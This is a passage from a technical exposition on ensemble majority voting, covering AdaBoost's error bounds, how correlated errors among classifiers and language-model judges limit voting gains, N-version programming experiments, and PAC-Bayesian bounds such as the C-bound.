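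B errs on inputs 4, 5 and 10, so its weighted error is 0.405 and its voting weight is only 0.19. A outvotes B whenever they differ, so the pair gives the same answers as A alone. To correct inputs 5 and 10, AdaBoost needs a member that classifies them correctly. If A and B were the only classifiers available, weak learning would fail, because both have an error of 100% when all the weight is on input 5.

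The bound on the training error takes three short steps:

- If the ensemble gets input i wrong, then yᵢf(xᵢ) is zero or negative, where yᵢ is the true label, so exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) is at least 1. The training error is therefore at most the average of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the training inputs.
- Following the weight updates from the first round to the last shows that this average equals the product of all the Zₜ.
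- With the voting weights above, Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1−εₜ)). Writing γₜ = 1/2 − εₜ turns this into √(1−4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²).

Multiplying over the rounds gives

$$\text{training error}\le\exp\!\left(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\right).$$

If every member beats chance by at least γ, AdaBoost's bound is exp(−2Tγ²). Hoeffding's bound for N independent voters has the same form, with p − 1/2 in place of γ, but the derivation of AdaBoost's bound does not assume that members err independently, or even that the training inputs are random. Instead of the independence Condorcet assumed, it requires members to beat chance on every set of weights, including those that concentrate on the mistakes of earlier members.

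Since the training error is a multiple of 1/n, it must be zero once the bound drops below 1/n. With 10,000 training inputs and γ = 0.1, this takes 461 rounds. The bound is loose for small ensembles, as Hoeffding's was. After two rounds with A and B, the bound is 0.91 and the training error is 0.3.

Even two identical training inputs with opposite labels violate the requirement, because when each has half the weight, every classifier has a weighted error of exactly 1/2. The repeated draws in the 60/40 example also violate it, since their accuracy is 0.35 when all the weight is on the hard inputs.

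A training error of zero does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Schapire notes that AdaBoost often tends not to overfit, meaning that its error on new data does not rise as rounds accumulate, and Høgsgaard proves how large that error can be. The theorem assumes that training and future inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that the weak learner succeeds on every sample from it, and that AdaBoost runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is then at most a constant times

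$$\frac{d\,\ln(n\gamma^2/d)}{n\gamma^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension of the members, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that the error can be this large in the worst case over a wide range of sample sizes, so in that range no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. The sample size n enters the main term only as nγ², so weaker members require more training data as well as more rounds. With γ = 0.1, for example, a training set of 100,000 inputs counts as 1,000 in that term.

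### Beating chance on every perturbed example

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the weak-learning condition to the case where an attacker can alter each input slightly, for instance by changing every pixel of an image by a small amount. The question is when some weighted vote over a given set of base classifiers has perfect adversarial accuracy on the training set, which means it labels every training input correctly under every permitted change.

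For two classes, their answer is that such a vote exists exactly when there is a fixed τ > 0 such that, for every probability distribution over the perturbed training examples, some base classifier is right with probability at least (1+τ)/2. With more classes, for every distribution of weight over combinations of example, perturbation and wrong label, some base classifier must choose the correct label more often than the competing wrong label.

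The classifier that beats chance may depend on the distribution. A single classifier that beat chance on every distribution would have to be right on every perturbed example, because a distribution can put all its weight on one example. There would then be no need for an ensemble.

The proof treats the problem as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution over perturbed examples, the defender chooses a weighting of the base classifiers, and the defender's payoff is the expected weight of correct votes minus that of incorrect ones. Suppose that for every distribution, some base classifier has a payoff of at least τ. By a minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first, so the defender can also fix one weighting in advance that has a payoff of at least τ on every perturbed example. Conversely, if a weighting has a payoff of at least τ on every perturbed example, then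 under any distribution the weighted average of its members' payoffs is at least τ, so at least one member must have a payoff of at least τ.

An example from the paper shows how fragile members can form a robust ensemble. The only training input is the point 0 on a line, and the attacker may move it by up to 1 in either direction. Each base classifier is wrong on one interval of length 0.1 somewhere in that range and right everywhere else. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can always fool it. But if three classifiers have intervals that do not overlap, no move fools more than one of them, so their majority vote is right everywhere.

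Beating chance on clean data is a far weaker property. Even if every base classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs, the condition fails if one perturbed training input fools them all, because the attacker can put all the weight on it. Attacks that transfer from one classifier to another produce such examples. An ensemble of three fixed detectors can fail the condition even when no example fools all three. If each pair has one perturbed example that fools both, an attacker can put a third of the weight on each of the three examples. Every detector is then right at most a third of the time, and no weighting of their votes classifies all three examples correctly.

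The theorem also covers only the training set, so it does not by itself guarantee anything about perturbed versions of inputs the classifiers have never seen. Zhang and colleagues boosted five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the best ensemble classified 54.4% of test images correctly, a modest gain over its first member alone (51.9%) and a larger single network (52.3%).

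Those figures do not show how much of the shortfall comes from testing on new images. The practical algorithm replaces the exact objective with a smooth approximation, and five rounds may not be enough to reach perfect accuracy even on the training set. The paper's results for single networks show more directly that accuracy under attack can fall on new images as training continues. With standard adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test images was 51.0% at the best point in training and 46.4% at the end.

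## How shared errors limit the gain

In Condorcet's theorem, adding members shrinks the error of a majority vote to zero only because the members err independently. Real members share some mistakes, so adding more stops helping long before the error reaches zero. The error correlation φ gives a first estimate of where that happens.

### The effective number of members

For each input, score a member 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of members that are right is the average of these N scores. Suppose that every member has accuracy p and that every pair has the same φ. Each score then has variance p(1−p), and any two scores have covariance φp(1−p). The variance of their sum consists of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, and turning the sum into an average divides it by N²:

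$$\frac{N\,p(1-p)+N(N-1)\,\varphi\,p(1-p)}{N^2}=\frac{p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\varphi\bigr)}{N}.$$

For independent members φ is 0, and the variance is p(1−p)/N. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of members, which is how many independent members would have a share that varies just as much:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\varphi}.$$

If φ is positive, this number approaches 1/φ as N grows and never passes it.

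| Members | φ = 0.05 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

By this measure, 100 members with a φ of 0.4 are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula to account for neighbours who give similar answers. If φ differs from pair to pair, the formula uses the average.

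A small variance keeps the share of right members close to p on almost every input. When members are correlated, the variance never falls below φp(1−p), so the majority can still be wrong on some inputs however many members vote. The formula does not give the number of such inputs, because it compares variances, and a majority vote depends only on whether the share exceeds one half.

### The same correlation, different majorities

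Three independent members with an accuracy of 0.6 produce a majority that is right 64.8% of the time. To find out how far dependence can move that figure, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers*, listed all 28 ways in which three such members can be right and wrong on ten inputs. The majority's accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. With members A, B and C, the two extremes look like this:

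- **Best case:** A and B are right on inputs 1 to 3, A and C on inputs 4 to 6, and B and C on inputs 7 to 9. All three are wrong on input 10. The majority is right on nine inputs.
- **Worst case:** All three are right on inputs 1 to 4. Only A is right on 5 and 6, only B on 7 and 8, and only C on 9 and 10. The majority is right on four inputs.

Each member is right on six inputs in both cases, which makes 18 right answers in total. The majority needs two right answers to be right on an input, so it can be right on at most nine. In the worst case, it is right on only four. All three members are right on those four inputs, and the other six right answers each fall on a different input, where the majority is wrong. For members with accuracy 0.6, the lowest possible majority accuracy falls towards 0.2 as the group grows, so the error rate approaches 0.8, twice the members' average.

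φ is −0.25 for every pair in the best case and 0.17 in the worst, which might suggest that a lower φ always means a better vote. Three other entries from the list of 28, the last of which is the worst case again, show that this is wrong. The row names describe how the majority mostly wins or loses.

| Arrangement | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Majority accuracy |
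|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wins | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Narrow losses | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

In all three arrangements, each member has an accuracy of 0.6, and each pair of members is wrong together on two inputs and disagrees on four. φ is 0.17 and the effective number of members is 2.25 in each arrangement. Every pairwise statistic is therefore the same, yet the majority vote is twice as accurate in one arrangement as in another.

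The pairwise figures don't determine the majority's accuracy, because it also depends on how often all three members are right. Both members of each pair are right on 40% of inputs, which adds up to 1.2 over the three pairs. That total counts an input once if exactly two members are right and three times if all three are. If t is the share of inputs on which all three are right, the majority's accuracy is therefore 1.2 − 2t. Here t can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

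*Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) similarly concludes that negative dependence between pairs of classifiers helps, but that its relation to accuracy is not straightforward. This is one reason Kuncheva and Whitaker raised doubts about using diversity measures to build ensembles.

Of the 28 arrangements, 12 beat independent voting, 11 exactly match one member's accuracy and five do worse than one member. These counts are not probabilities, and Kuncheva and colleagues point out that nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. The variance formula also limits negative correlation, because a variance cannot be below zero. The average φ must therefore be at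 least −1/(N−1), which is −0.5 for three members but only −0.1 for eleven.

### Why separately built members fail together

Members can share mistakes without sharing any parts. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained this with a model of computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the probability that a program fails on it, when one picks the program at random from all those that a team might have written. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure probability:

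$$E[\theta^2]=\bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual probability is higher by the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So when inputs differ in difficulty, programs from two teams that never communicate will still fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

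Programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts. Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on one input in 40,000, but they actually do so on one in 400. A two-out-of-three vote gains nothing here, because it also fails on half of the difficult inputs.

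The error correlation in the model is φ = Var(θ)/(q(1−q)), where q is the mean difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič use the same formula for repeated samples from one language model.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the methods have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the joint failure probability of one program from each is

$$E[\theta_1\theta_2]=E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

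Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independent programs would. Mixing methods is still reasonable when the covariance is positive. Since (θ₁−θ₂)² is never negative, a mixed pair's joint failure probability is at most the average of the two same-method pairs' probabilities. However, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs built by the better method.

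For ensembles of detectors, this means that a different supplier or a different random seed helps only if it changes which inputs are difficult.

#### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming applies majority voting to software. Several teams write the same program, all versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. Its expected reliability depended on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

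Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who wrote 27 programs. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment after passing 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results each program produced per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

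The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher failure rate than any of them had, the chance of eight or more failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

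When the students were asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. Two programs that failed on the same input had therefore not necessarily made the same mistake, and a separate vote on each result might still have succeeded. The number of coincident failures is thus an upper limit on how often such a vote would fail. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

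Developers also can't simply test whether highly reliable versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion, and checking that would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

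The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to those versions too. If one model writes them all, the difficulty of an input is how often that model's programs fail on it.

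### A common factor and an error floor

The variance formula does not give the error of a large correlated ensemble, because pairs alone do not determine it. A model of how the errors arise can fill the gap. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each member j has a hidden score on each input:

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j.$$

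U is a factor common to all members and is low when the input is difficult for all of them, while ξⱼ is specific to member j. U and ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the latent correlation between any two members' scores. A member with accuracy p errs when its score falls below the threshold F⁻¹(1−p), where F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The error of an endlessly large ensemble follows in three steps:

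1. For a fixed value of U, the members err independently, so the share that errs settles at the probability that any one of them does.
2. That probability is above 1/2 exactly when √ρ·U is below the threshold, because ξⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative.
3. The majority is therefore wrong whenever U is below F⁻¹(1−p)/√ρ, and this happens with probability

$$F\!\left(\frac{F^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

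Turkmen and colleagues prove that when the two classes are equally common, the best possible rule for combining the votes also has this error. Neither more members nor better weights can bring the error below this floor.

For members with 90% accuracy, F⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. At a latent correlation of 0.5, dividing this by √0.5 gives −1.81, so the error floor is about 3.5%. Three members would reduce the error from 10% to 6.6%, about half of the possible reduction. The floor is 0.2% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 7.6% at 0.8.

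The latent correlation differs from φ, and in this example a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of about 0.25, so the effective number of members can rise to 4. That figure is too optimistic here, since even three independent members with 90% accuracy would err on only 2.8% of inputs, which is below the floor.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version of the model, with a separate correlation for each pair of members, to 12 language models' answers to medical exam questions. The language models were GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat, Llama 3.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question became two true-or-false statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong one. The average latent correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.35 for members with 75% accuracy, roughly the middle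 of the group.

The fitted model reproduced the joint error rates of pairs by construction. The number of models that err at the same time is a better test because the fit did not use it directly, and the predicted distribution of that number closely matched the data. For these models, a common-factor structure therefore appears to supply much of the information that pairwise correlation leaves out.

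Taking correlations into account when choosing members helped only a little. Turkmen and colleagues built ensembles one model at a time, adding whichever model gave the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, their best ensemble had five models and was wrong on 16.3% of statements, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models combined. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% in one of the runs.

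### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the broadest measurement of shared errors. They compared 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each leaderboard has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options.

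Some of the most similar pairs were obviously related. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which share a language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated relationship, did so more than 99% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Choosing the strongest models from several companies may therefore still produce an ensemble with many shared errors.

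This measure is a limited guide to detectors because it shows how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. With only two labels, two members that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure would be 100% for any pair. The random baseline is also too low, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

#### Nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ directly with nine judges from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI collection and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli repeated the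 test on two related collections, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
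| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the panel beat its average member (67.5%) by 4.5 percentage points, but it beat the best judge, Qwen3-32B, by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. On the other three tests the panel lost to the best judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas Kohli's independence model predicts less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time.

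Different prompts and a higher sampling temperature barely changed φ. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Mixing developers reduced it only slightly, as φ averaged 0.389 for judges from different developers and was about 0.44 for each of the two same-developer pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger difference on the medical questions, with latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The benefit of mixing developers seems to depend on the task and the particular models.

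Some of the MNLI errors may come from ambiguous items. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators supported the answer labeled correct. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because RewardBench has fixed answers and its φ is even higher.

Kohli also attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall against independent judges on MNLI to shared difficulty, measured by three levels of disagreement among human annotators. In Eckhardt and Lee's sense, an item is difficult if models tend to get it wrong, even when humans find it easy. Kohli's result therefore shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to where models fail, and is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of shared errors.

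#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The most recent measurement, from October 2026, uses newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, put 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to 15 models:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro (accuracy 0.905), Claude Opus 4.5 (0.869), GPT-5.4 (0.859) and GLM 5.2 (0.856);
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Qwen3 235B, Nemotron Super 49B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Nova Lite 1.0 and Command R, with accuracies from 0.803 down to 0.577.

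The majority vote scored 0.843, above the average member's 0.746 but below each of the top four models. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Weak members explain part of the majority's loss to the best model, since equal voting lets them outvote it, but they cannot explain most of it. If the 15 models had made independent errors at these same rates, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Some shared failures came from the questions. Several referred to a document that the models had not received or to a ruling issued after their training, and one contained a mistake.

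Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answers. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of fifteen random guessers choosing among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Whether better weights could recover the loss

Kohli's claim that with about 2.2 effective votes "no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective" is mathematically false. The effective number depends only on the average φ, and the narrow-losses arrangement has an effective number of 2.25, close to the panel's. In that arrangement, equal voting is right on four of ten inputs, and reversing C's vote by giving it a weight of −1 raises this to eight. A rule that follows a unanimous vote and otherwise sides with the lone dissenter is right on all ten.

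This works because the errors are dependent in a predictable way. A split vote in that arrangement always means that two members are wrong. Turkmen and colleagues give a general account in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the true label, Xⱼ the vote of a candidate member and Eⱼ its right-or-wrong indicator, with S for the members already chosen. If errors do not depend on the true label, the information that the candidate adds is

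$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)=I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S).$$

The first term rewards an accurate candidate, and the second penalises one whose votes repeat the other members' votes. The last term has a plus sign, so errors that depend on the other members' errors can add information.

Kohli's own results are also less conclusive than the claim. Following the best judge is a form of weighting that gives that judge a weight of one and the others zero. On SNLI, it beats the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points, which closes 46% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. It closes 41% of the gap on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. Kohli says that the stable aggregation methods close at most 11% of the gap. Kohli objects that finding the best judge requires labelled data, but so does weighting votes by accuracy, which is one of the methods in the comparison.

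That weighting was a weak test because the judges' accuracies on MNLI are so similar, between 0.644 and 0.718. With weights this close, any five judges outweigh the other four, so the weights can change the outcome only by breaking a tie. Ties occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items, and weighting gained 0.2 points. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine judges choosing between two answers cannot tie, the weighted vote scored the same as the majority vote.

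Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench and from 77.7% to 78.4% on SNLI, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors without labels, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI.

Even a clever rule would probably not recover much on MNLI. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. A rule that uses only the votes could correct those 29 only by overruling unanimous panels, which are right ten times as often as they are wrong. On the other items, the best rule might depend on the exact pattern of votes. Nine judges with three possible answers can produce 19,683 patterns, far too many to learn from 1,000 items. Turkmen and colleagues ran into this problem with 13 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Their rule, which looked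 up the most likely answer for each pattern, erred on 14.1% of statements with six well-chosen models and on 17.1% with all 13.

An ensemble can gain more by using its members' reasoning as well as their votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an auditor, a language model that reads the reasoning behind the answers. It finds where the members' arguments diverge, compares the evidence for each branch and follows the one with stronger evidence. They trained it on examples in which the number of members supporting an answer was not a reliable guide to whether it was correct. With groups of small Llama and Qwen models, the auditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four reasoning tests.

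The auditor found the right answer on 65% of the grade-school maths problems where the majority was wrong but at least one member was right. The overall gain of 3.2 points is more informative, because majority voting scores zero on these problems by definition, and an auditor that always sided with a lone dissenter would also do well on them. The gain also requires members that show their reasoning, which a detector that outputs only a score does not do.

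## Bounds from measured error and disagreement

The common-factor model predicts a large ensemble's error only if the members' errors follow the pattern it assumes. Whatever the pattern, an engineer can use a few measured averages, such as the members' error rates and how often they disagree, to calculate an upper bound on the majority vote's error rate that holds for any ensemble with those averages.

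Suppose that five detectors judge the same 1,000 labelled inputs, with these results:

| Detectors wrong | None | One | Two | Three | Four or five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The majority is wrong on the 100 inputs where three detectors are wrong, so its error rate is 10%. A bound uses only averages from this table.

Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly chosen input. The mean of W is the members' average error rate, L, which is 20% here. Two members drawn at random with replacement are both wrong on a given input with probability W², so the mean joint error rate, J, is the mean of W², which is 8% here. With two classes, J = L − D/2, where D is the mean disagreement rate, so D is 24%.

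J and D include each member's pairing with itself. Over the ten pairs of different detectors, the average disagreement rate is 30% and the average joint error rate is 5%. Multiplying the average disagreement rate by (N−1)/N, which is 4/5 for five members, gives D.

### Three bounds that allow any dependence

The majority can be wrong only where at least half of the members are wrong, so its error rate is at most the probability that W is 1/2 or more. Markov's inequality limits that probability. If W is at least 1/2 on a share q of the inputs, those inputs alone add at least q/2 to the mean of W. So q/2 cannot exceed L, and

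$$\text{vote error}\le 2L.$$

This first-order bound gives 40% for the five detectors. It can never show that the majority vote beats the average member, because 2L is never below L. A construction by Theisen and colleagues shows that the average error rate alone cannot give a better bound. For example, if 50 of 101 members never err and the other 51 all err on the same 20% of inputs, the average error rate is 10.1%, but the majority vote is wrong on 20% of inputs, almost twice the average.

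The same argument works for W², which is at least 1/4 whenever W is at least 1/2. It gives the second-order bound,

$$\text{vote error}\le 4J,$$

which is 32% in the example. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* introduced it as a way to take shared errors into account. It is lower than the first-order bound when J is less than half of L, which for two classes means that D exceeds L. If all members are identical, J equals L and the bound is four times a single member's error rate. At the other extreme, suppose that each of M members errs on its own separate 1/M of the inputs. The second-order bound is then 4/M², compared with 2/M for the first-order bound.

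The second-order bound is loose when errors are independent. As members are added, J approaches L² and the bound levels off at 4L², although the ensemble's true error goes to zero.

Subtracting a constant μ, smaller than 1/2, from W before squaring fixes this. Wherever the vote is wrong, W − μ is at least 1/2 − μ, so

$$\text{vote error}\le\frac{J-2\mu L+\mu^2}{\left(\tfrac12-\mu\right)^2}.$$

Setting μ to zero gives back 4J. The best choice is μ = L − (J−L²)/(1/2−L), and for L below 1/2 it produces the C-bound:

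$$\text{vote error}\le\frac{J-L^2}{J-L+\tfrac14}.$$

The numerator is the variance of W. For the five detectors the bound is 0.04/0.13, or about 31%. Lacasse and colleagues first derived the bound in 2007 from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which limits the probability that a variable exceeds its mean by a given amount. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Wu, Masegosa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version with μ, which has the advantage that nothing in the denominator has to be estimated from data.

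The C-bound is never higher than the second-order bound. All three bounds are equal when J is half of L. If J is larger, the first-order bound is the lowest.

For independent members with 70% accuracy, the C-bound is 32% with 11 members and 9.3% with 51, while Hoeffding's bound is 41.5% and 1.7%. The C-bound is looser than Hoeffding's bound in large groups because it falls only in proportion to 1/N, but it remains valid when the members' errors are dependent.

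#### Strength and correlation in random forests

As Theisen and colleagues note, Leo Breiman proved a very similar bound in his 2001 paper on random forests. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Breiman describes a forest by two numbers. Its strength, s, is the average share of trees that vote for the right class minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong one. With two classes, s is 1 − 2L. The correlation, c, measures how far the trees are right and wrong together. If two-class members are equally accurate, c is the average error correlation over all pairs, including self-pairs, and it equals one divided by the effective number of members. The two bounds are then

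$$\text{Breiman: }\frac{c\,(1-s^2)}{s^2},\qquad \text{C-bound: }\frac{c\,(1-s^2)}{s^2+c\,(1-s^2)}.$$

If the five detectors are equally accurate, s is 0.6 and c is 0.25, so Breiman's bound is 44% and the C-bound is 31%. Dropping the factor 1 − s² from Breiman's bound leaves the ratio c/s². This gives a looser bound of 69%, but the ratio is easier to interpret because a forest with a low ratio has accurate trees that rarely err together.

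This form also shows how much independence the C-bound needs to certify a gain over the average member. For equally accurate members, the effective number of members must exceed

$$\frac{4(1-L)^2}{(1-2L)^2}.$$

This threshold is 7.1 when L is 20%, and above 4 for every positive L. The C-bound therefore cannot be used to prove a gain for panels like Kohli's, which have an effective number between 2.0 and 2.5, even when there is one.

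#### A sharper count for small ensembles

The three bounds hold for ensembles of any size, so they must allow for votes in which exactly half the weight is wrong. Five equally weighted detectors cannot split evenly. If their majority is wrong, at least three detectors are wrong, so both detectors are wrong in at least three of the ten pairs. By Markov's inequality, the vote's error is therefore at most 10/3 of the joint error rate over pairs of different detectors. In the example, the joint error rate is 5%, so the vote's error is at most 16.7%, which is below the average member's 20%.

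For any odd N, the factor is 4N/(N+1), which is 3 for three members. The earlier narrow-losses arrangement reaches this limit, with a joint error rate of 20% and a majority vote that is wrong on 60% of inputs.

### The competence condition

In the 101-member ensemble, the majority loses by 51 votes to 50 on a fifth of the inputs and never wins by such a narrow margin. Theisen and colleagues exclude such cases with their competence condition. It requires that, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

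$$P\left(t\le W<\tfrac12\right)\;\ge\;P\left(\tfrac12\le W\le 1-t\right).$$

At t = 0.4, for example, inputs on which at least 40% but less than 50% of the members err must be at least as common as inputs on which 50% to 60% err. The five detectors meet the condition because two of them are wrong on 200 inputs, while three are wrong on only 100.

An ensemble can fail this condition even when its members are much better than random. The 101-member ensemble fails it although every member is at least 80% accurate. The repeated draws in the earlier 60/40 example also fail it, because 65% of draws are wrong on the hard inputs and no inputs have between 35% and 50% of draws wrong.

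#### Why a competent ensemble does not lose to its average member

The proof by Theisen and colleagues can be pictured as matching inputs. Under competence, every input that the majority gets wrong has its own partner that the majority gets right. If a share w of the members err on the first input, at least 1 − w of them err on its partner. The two shares sum to at least 1, so each such pair adds at least 1 to the total of W over all inputs. The majority's error rate therefore cannot exceed the mean of W, which is L.

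Squaring the shares gives a second result. Since w² + (1−w)² is never less than 1/2, each error of the majority also adds at least 1/2 to the total of W². Hence

$$\text{vote error}\le 2J,$$

half of the second-order bound. With two classes, 2J is the same as 2L − D. For the five detectors it is 16%.

| Bound | Two-class formula | Five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 2L | 40% |
| Second-order | 4J | 32% |
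| C-bound | (J−L²)/(J−L+1/4) | 31% |
| With competence | 2J | 16% |
| Actual vote error | | 10% |

Of the bounds that hold for any number of members, only the one that assumes competence guarantees an improvement here, and it does so only relative to the average member. The table of results is consistent with one detector that errs on 4% of inputs and four that err on 24% each. In that case the average error rate is still 20% and the ensemble is still competent, but the majority vote makes two and a half times as many errors as the best detector.

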